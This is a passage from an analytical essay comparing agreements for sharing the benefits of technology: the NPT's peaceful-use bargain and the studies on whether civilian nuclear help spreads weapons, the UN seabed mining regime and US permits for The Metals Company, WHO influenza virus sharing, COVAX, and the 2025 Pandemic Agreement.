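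Article IV is the more important of these. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that can help must cooperate in developing civilian uses, taking account of poorer countries' needs. Article III adds that inspections should not hamper economic development. Article V promises cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. This benefit looked valuable in 1968, but nobody has ever claimed it.

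However, Article IV deliberately does not say how much states must share. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the negotiators rejected amendments from several countries that would have guaranteed those countries fuel and the technology to make it. The United States made clear that the article would not override its export controls or require anyone to supply anything. Like Britain in 1943, the non-nuclear states accepted a promise that let the other side decide how much to share.

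### Was it a bargain?

The historian Dane Swango argues that the NPT was never an exchange of technology for restraint. Swango writes that when the United States signed the treaty, it had not committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share technology with some states that did not join.

Stafford and Trager disagree. They treat the treaty as a real example of their model, in which a leader shares ordinary technology to keep a laggard out of a dangerous race. In their view, the promise of civilian help was essential to persuading the states that would have to give something up. They point out that, in Swango's own account, both non-aligned states and allies of the superpowers said they could not join such an unequal system without getting something in return.

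Stafford and Trager's argument about participation is convincing, since the superpowers added the promise because other states demanded it. Swango's evidence is about compliance. It suggests that in 1968 nothing obliged suppliers to give members more help than outsiders, and states have no reason to join for help they can get as outsiders.

That changed after India, which had not joined, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Suppliers formed a group to coordinate their export rules. In 1978 the United States passed a law that required non-nuclear states to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities before signing a cooperation agreement with it. The law also provided for halting exports to any such country that tested a nuclear device (Congressional Research Service 2026), so a state could now lose access to the technology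 by breaking its promise.

The recipients see the same controls as a broken promise by the suppliers. The lawyer Dan Joyner, in a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), writes that limits on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, arguably breach Article IV. Goodman, a former State Department official, finds little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. But the suppliers have not applied their rules consistently. In 2008 they exempted India, which had tested weapons and refused to join the treaty.

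The International Atomic Energy Agency spends modest amounts on technical assistance. Goodman reports that its annual spending rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than inflation, population growth and new members would account for. The 2024 total is less than $1 million per member. Most cooperation takes place through separate deals between governments and companies. The number of countries with nuclear power has grown from six to more than 30.

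### Does civilian help discourage weapons programmes?

A state that learns to run a reactor also learns some of what it needs to make a bomb. According to the encyclopedia entry *nuclear proliferation*, the American "Atoms for Peace" programme trained thousands of foreign scientists in the 1950s, and many of them later worked on secret weapons programmes. So sharing nuclear technology might increase the risk that nuclear weapons spread, which it was supposed to reduce.

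The clearest numbers are for the most dangerous kind of help, which Kroenig (2009) calls sensitive assistance in *Importing the Bomb*. This means help designing a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that could produce such material. Of the 156 countries Kroenig followed between 1945 and 2000, twelve received sensitive assistance. After adjusting for factors such as wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig found that recipients were about eight times as likely as other countries to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, sensitive assistance made success about four times as likely. The estimated effect was even larger when Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries.

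These multiples are imprecise, because only nine countries acquired weapons in the period and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Within the study's margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about two to 28 times. Suppliers also did not choose recipients at random. France gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design, and Israel probably would not have received all that unless it wanted a bomb. Industrial capacity raised the risk about thirtyfold, more than foreign help did.

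Article IV is mostly about ordinary civilian technology, which Kroenig excluded. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann examined civilian assistance using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Stafford and Trager cite a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which looked at help from the International Atomic Energy Agency itself, as further evidence that states receiving technical assistance are more likely to pursue weapons.

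Here too, suppliers may have picked the countries that were already most interested in a bomb. A companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009), found that countries gave civilian nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, and found very little sign that they used it to reward restraint. If suppliers help friends who have dangerous enemies, those friends will often want nuclear weapons whether or not they receive reactors.

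Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that such studies miss the main benefit. After 1974, once most suppliers had made their help conditional, the offer of technology persuaded some states to join the NPT, and membership makes a later weapons programme harder to pursue. In Gibbons's case studies of how governments decided, states such as Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to obtain Western technology. Stafford and Trager add that in Fuhrmann's own statistics, treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme. That could be because the treaty restrains them or because states that do not want weapons are more willing to sign.

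Both findings can be true, because nuclear technology makes a state more able to build a bomb, while the threat of losing it makes the state less willing to. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, an article in *International Security*, argues that the second effect largely offsets the first, because a country with an energy programme attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions. Nobody has measured the total effect of sharing, which includes its effect on states that would never have joined without the offer. The case for sharing is much stronger for reactors and medical equipment than for enrichment plants, which give the recipient a short route to a weapon and make it less dependent on its suppliers.

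Conditions are also less effective when suppliers compete. Egypt now buys nuclear technology from Russia and China and has not accepted the strictest form of inspection. It can play suppliers off against each other, much as a discoverer could with two sellers of the same raw material.

### The promise to disarm and the 2026 conference

In the 1968 NPT, the nuclear states also promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. This is the closest the treaty comes to making the discoverers give up some of what they gained from the discovery, and it is the promise they have the least reason to keep. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, the American and Soviet drafters refused to make disarmament and non-proliferation conditional on each other because they feared this would block progress on both. They also refused to require particular steps.

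The non-nuclear states had one way to apply pressure. They could threaten not to renew the Non-Proliferation Treaty when its original 25-year term ended. They gave up that threat in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a set of political commitments. They now rely mainly on conferences every five years that review how well members are keeping their promises.

The latest NPT review conference ended in New York in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the chair did not say who had blocked agreement among the 191 parties. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme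 that the United States insisted on including. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that single regional disputes also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022.

Iran's case involves nearly every dispute about the treaty. Iran claims a right to enrich uranium for civilian use, and it has enriched some to near weapons grade. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a war against it in February 2026. Iran calls the attacks illegal, while the United States calls Iran a "prolific treaty violator". Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in 2025. A ban on further supplies does little harm to a state that already has most of the civilian technology it wants, so Iran's opponents turned to broader sanctions and then to force.

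The conference also showed how little the others could get on disarmament. The chair wrote four drafts. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last had dropped criticism of the expansion of arsenals, a call for a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. States could not agree even on this weaker text. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

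The treaty remains in force without an agreed document, and the next review is due in 2031. Any member can leave on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. It tested a bomb three years later. For most other members, leaving would put nuclear imports at risk and might encourage a neighbour to leave too. These risks give them a reason to stay even if the nuclear states never disarm, and are also why these members' complaints have so little influence.

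## What do agreements on seabed minerals and vaccines show?

Britain lost access to American atomic research once it had little left to bargain with. States have also promised to share things that only a few of them could produce, namely deep-seabed metals and vaccines against future pandemics. These promises involve many more countries and much less secrecy than the atomic case, and the countries hoping for a share had different things to withhold.

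### The common heritage of mankind

In the 1960s mining companies became interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Only a few companies, mostly from the United States, Western Europe and Japan, seemed able to collect them. Developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds, and those that mined the same metals on land also wanted protection from new competition.

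Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set out a system for sharing the gains from seabed mining. Articles 136 and 137 make the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any part of it, and members must not recognise such claims. A new body in Jamaica, the International Seabed Authority, would license mining companies, collect payments from them and distribute the money.

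The Authority was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. An applicant for a site had to survey enough seabed for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. This is like letting one child cut a cake and another choose. Even an applicant that knew more than the Authority had a reason to divide the area fairly, because it could be left with the worse half.

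Members had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. Under the Convention's Annex III, contractors also had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms whenever the Authority asked. So developing countries would have received some productive capacity as well as money, and they could have kept using that capacity if the payments stopped.

In 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, partly because it made the transfer of technology compulsory. Britain and West Germany did not sign either, and several other industrial states signed but did not ratify. The Convention needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Almost all of them came from developing countries, the last in 1993, so the Convention was about to take effect without most of the states expected to do the mining.

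The participation constraint failed here. The negotiators fixed the terms before anyone had mined the nodules commercially, but everyone knew roughly who would be able to. In the running example, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning refuses any fixed split that gives it less than 81 of the 100. The industrial states also had a tolerable outside option. The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, several others followed, and they agreed not to license overlapping sites.

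States that rejected Part XI could also benefit from the rest of the Convention, such as its rules on navigation, without joining. The United States has generally treated the Convention as a statement of customary law, which applies to non-members too, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). The members could not easily withhold those benefits from states that stayed out.

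### What the 1994 Agreement removed

In 1990, the UN Secretary-General began informal talks to persuade the industrial states to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which removed most of what those states had objected to.

| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Contractors supply it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or form joint ventures |
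| The Enterprise | Members help pay for its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it begins with joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | No ceiling |
| Changing the system | A review conference can eventually bind states that disagree | The Council must approve amendments first |

The changes to voting mattered as much. The Authority's Council has 36 members, divided into chambers. Large consumers of the metals fill one four-member chamber, and large investors in seabed mining fill another. Three states in either chamber can block an important decision. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber, so two investor states can save the plan. The Agreement also reserves a Council seat for the country that had the largest economy in 1994, the United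 States.

Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997. The developing countries kept the reserved sites, a fund for countries whose own mines suffered, and a right to payments at rates that members would set later. In the running example's terms, the industrial states signed once the developing countries had accepted a much smaller s and given the industrial states control over later changes to it. The International Seabed Authority's 2025 edition of Part XI prints the abandoned provisions in italics at the ends of the articles.

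The developing countries may also have given up fairly little by making these concessions. Metal prices had disappointed investors, commercial mining looked distant, and many governments had come to favour markets over international planning. The developing countries might have held out longer for a share of the minerals if companies had been about to mine them.

### The American route around the treaty

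The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention. This made little practical difference until a Canadian company, The Metals Company (TMC), was nearly ready to mine. TMC held exploration contracts with the Authority through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 Agreement that gives the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider any application a company has made. The Authority missed the 2023 deadline for these rules, known as the mining code. TMC planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025, but that March it announced that it would ask the United States for a permit instead.

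In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 law. The order also asked officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing scheme would be feasible, but US law does not currently include one. Congress once taxed seabed minerals at 0.75 percent of their value to fund contributions under a future treaty, but the tax lapsed in 1990 before anyone had mined enough to owe it.

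The law-firm article *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that in January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. TMC's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich area between Hawaii and Mexico. Part of the area it applied for overlaps with sites that TMC's other subsidiaries are exploring under contracts with the Authority. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the Zone, and nine are reportedly in talks with the US government.

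As of early December 2026, NOAA has not issued TMC a commercial permit. TMC expects a decision on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). But *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), from the conservative opinion site PJ Media, explains that this decision is only about certifying the application. NOAA would then have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments. In May, TMC expected to finish the whole process by the end of March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

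NOAA has already certified a separate TMC application, for exploration alone. Conservation groups challenged the certification in court in September, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the United States awarded its first exploration leases in its own waters, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). Those leases don't conflict with the common heritage rule, which covers only the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

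### How the treaty's members have responded

China's foreign ministry said that Trump's order violated international law, and the Authority began to investigate whether any of its contractors had broken their obligations. But the Authority has so far done little to punish TMC. In July 2026 the Council delayed the mining code again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The contract belongs to TMC's Nauru subsidiary, and a Greenpeace statement on the Czech news site Ekolist.cz, *Greenpeace*, accused the Authority of rewarding a company that was trying to escape its control.

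The Authority may have had little choice but to extend the subsidiary's contract. Under the 1994 Agreement, exploration contracts last 15 years. The Authority must extend one by up to five years if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its terms but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. To refuse, the Council would probably have had to show that the subsidiary was responsible for what another part of TMC was doing in Washington.

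The annual assembly of the Authority's 172 members also ended without a mining code, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*. The assembly gave mining companies provisional observer status. More than 45 members now want a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but has not approved any commercial mining.

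The American move is mainly another test of the participation constraint, because the United States never agreed to share. Staying outside the agreement became more attractive to it once a company was willing to mine under American law. The compliance constraint remains untested because no contractor has yet earned any commercial mining income that it would have to share.

The members do have some leverage, because nodules are worth little until someone separates the metals. PJ Media reports that TMC still has to secure existing plants overseas or develop new ones in the United States. China alone refined 78 percent of the world's cobalt in 2024. If members refused to process or buy metals from unlicensed mines, those mines would be much less profitable. But if one country refused the business, another might take it, and the American government wants to mine the seabed partly to depend less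 on China. The members also have different aims. Some want royalties from mining, while others want a moratorium, which would leave no royalties to share for now.

### Indonesia's virus samples

Countries without vaccine factories had more leverage over influenza. Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent flu viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and manufacturers have used them to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, where the H5N1 strain of bird flu was killing many people, stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that the country gave its viruses away and probably couldn't afford the vaccines.

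This fear proved reasonable in the swine flu pandemic of 2009. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. Australia made the Australian manufacturer CSL supply Australians before it shipped an order to the United States. The WHO eventually distributed about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the pandemic had peaked.

In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share viruses that could cause a pandemic through a common network, and any manufacturer that wants samples from it signs a contract with the WHO. A vaccine manufacturer must choose at least two commitments, such as donating about a tenth of its output during a pandemic, reserving a similar amount for the WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together contribute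 $28 million a year.

By the late 2010s the contracts covered roughly a tenth of expected pandemic vaccine production, or more than 400 million doses by the WHO's estimate. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so the companies have not yet had to deliver any. They have mostly paid the annual contributions.

The Framework satisfied the participation constraint because manufacturers needed samples and the promise required little of them until a pandemic began. It is much less certain that it satisfies the compliance constraint. A company needs the virus to develop its vaccine, but once it has a sample, the country that supplied it has nothing more to withhold. As the pandemic spreads, many other countries can also supply the virus.

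The WHO could exclude a company that broke its contract from samples of the next pandemic virus, but that might be a weak threat because the next pandemic could be decades away. The last four influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss 11 years away counts for about 31 percent of its full value, and a loss 40 years away for about 1.5 percent. Withholding the seasonal viruses that manufacturers need every year would hurt the company much sooner. But the Framework doesn't cover seasonal viruses, and countries that withheld them would make everyone's seasonal flu vaccine worse, including their own.

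Genetic sequencing has further weakened the leverage of countries that hold virus samples. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a physical sample. A country that wants something in return for sharing a virus now has to control the sequence data as well as the samples.

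### COVAX

COVAX, which the WHO and two vaccine organisations set up in 2020, came closer to the insurance in the running example. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so COVAX planned to buy doses of several and distribute them to all participating countries. Aid would pay for poorer countries' doses, and richer countries could buy doses through COVAX in case the vaccines they had ordered themselves failed.

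But rich countries could also insure themselves by ordering many vaccines directly. Britain had ordered seven by the end of 2020. Rich countries therefore had little reason to rely on COVAX, and their orders put them ahead of it in the queue.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of them on time. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, and had delivered nearly 2 billion to 146 countries and territories when it closed at the end of 2023.

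Much of the early shortfall came from India's restrictions on vaccine exports. COVAX had planned to get most of its first doses from the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. COVAX's supporters had provided $300 million in advance to help the Institute expand production. India imposed the restrictions in March 2021, as infections surged. By then COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Institute and expected up to 90 million more in March and April. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, warned in May that COVAX would soon be about 190 million doses short. Exports to COVAX did not resume until November.

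Governments other than India's also interfered. In the same month Italy used European Union rules to block a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, and the United States gave its own vaccine manufacturers priority for scarce materials. South Korea, which had far fewer infections than India at the time, let a local plant keep supplying AstraZeneca doses to COVAX.

COVAX had a contract with the Institute, but the Institute could not export without India's permission. Advance payment had secured production capacity but not the doses. COVAX could offer India future orders, but it could not threaten India with a loss large enough to outweigh the political danger of exporting vaccines while Indians were dying. In effect, k was close to zero when the temptation to keep the doses was greatest.

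Suppose a country's factories produce 10 million vaccine doses a week and its own people need 100 million. If it keeps everything, it has enough in ten weeks. Under a smaller obligation to share, exporting a tenth of each week's production would delay this by about eight days, and exporting a fifth would delay it by about two and a half weeks. A government might accept the eight-day delay for a mild disease. During a severe outbreak, even that could cause many deaths and be very hard to defend.

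### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under Article 12 (text in "The World and Japan" Database), participating manufacturers will sign binding contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they will give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them. They must donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of the target share at affordable prices.

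The obligations on governments are much weaker. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), members recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted and temporary, but they don't promise to let vaccines leave the country. A committee, which must be "non-punitive", will review how members carry out the agreement. Disputes between two members go to arbitration only if both agree. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that negotiators settled technology transfer last because some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary and others wanted firmer obligations. The final text mostly provides for transfer "as mutually agreed".

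The agreement is also unfinished. An annex is meant to set out how viruses will be exchanged for vaccines, and the agreement can't open for signature until the members adopt that annex. They missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. The African countries want the countries that supply viruses to keep control of samples and raw data, and want users to accept binding obligations early on. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with more flexible access.

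If anyone can download a virus's genetic sequence without signing anything, a manufacturer has little reason to promise doses in return for it. But strict controls could slow research and drive companies to get the data elsewhere, which would leave the supplying countries with less leverage.

Developing countries want the terms settled before the next pandemic. In September 2026, several groups of them called for standard contracts with manufacturers, an idea the EU opposes (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Buder's account suggests a narrower disagreement, since both proposals include binding contracts. The developing countries want the annex to contain complete contracts. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate the rest with each company. Negotiating later would give manufacturers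 more room to bargain, especially if a pandemic had already begun.

At the eighth round of talks, in mid-September, the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026)). The ninth round ended on 13 November with what one of the chairs called significant progress on both access and benefits, and three more rounds will follow between January and March (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). The members still aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

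The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine manufacturers, will probably not take part. By its own account, it left the WHO in January 2026, as the Canadian opinion outlet Rebel News notes in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). American companies might still sign contracts with the WHO if they needed the samples, but their government would not have committed to letting them export the doses.

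### Comparing the agreements

| | Terms fixed before the winners were known? | What the others could withhold | Payment due when temptation is greatest? | Who could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seabed minerals | Before any mining, but the likely winners were obvious | Legal recognition, processing and markets | Not necessarily: payments would be regular, once mining begins | The Authority and an international tribunal, against members and contractors only |
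| Influenza framework | Yes, though the main manufacturers were known | Virus samples, before a vaccine exists | Yes for doses, no for annual contributions | The WHO, against companies only |
| COVAX | Partly: nobody knew which vaccines would work | Very little beyond future orders | Yes | Nobody, against a government that blocked exports |
| Pandemic Agreement | Yes, if members finish the annex before the next pandemic | Samples and genetic data | Yes | The WHO, against companies that sign; arbitration between states only by consent |

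Agreeing early helped less than one would expect from the theory of insurance, because the states weren't equally uncertain. Although nobody knew when seabed mining would become profitable or which vaccine would work, it was clear which countries had the engineers and factories. Countries with little chance of winning could not offer the likely winners much insurance in return for a share of the gains.

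Virus samples were the strongest leverage in any of the four agreements, and they persuaded companies to sign. But manufacturers need the samples months before the doses are due, so countries give up this leverage before they receive the doses. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries kept their leverage because they could go on using ozone-depleting chemicals if the money stopped. A vaccine agreement could get closer to this by providing benefits earlier, for example by building factories in poorer regions before a pandemic. A country with its own factory would not depend on another government to allow vaccine exports in an emergency, although it might still need imported materials.

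Agreements with companies also carry a risk that the two-state model leaves out, because a government may stop a company from keeping a promise the company is willing to keep. The influenza contracts share this weakness with COVAX's contract with the Serum Institute. They would be more reliable if the governments of the countries with the factories had promised not to block shipments.

Four agreements are too few to show which of these features matters most, and they aren't independent, because the drafters of the Pandemic Agreement learned from the influenza framework and COVAX. Only COVAX has faced an emergency. It lacked leverage, had to collect doses at the worst time and could not enforce its contract against a government, so its experience can't show whether fixing just one of these problems would have been enough. South Korea's continued exports suggest temptation mattered, but South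 Korea also differed from India in wealth, population and the number of doses it was supposed to supply.

None of the four agreements covers a technology that gives one state a decisive advantage, either. A state that mines nodules or makes the first vaccine still needs other states for trade and much else, which gives them leverage even if they choose not to use it. The discoverer of a more powerful technology might not need them.
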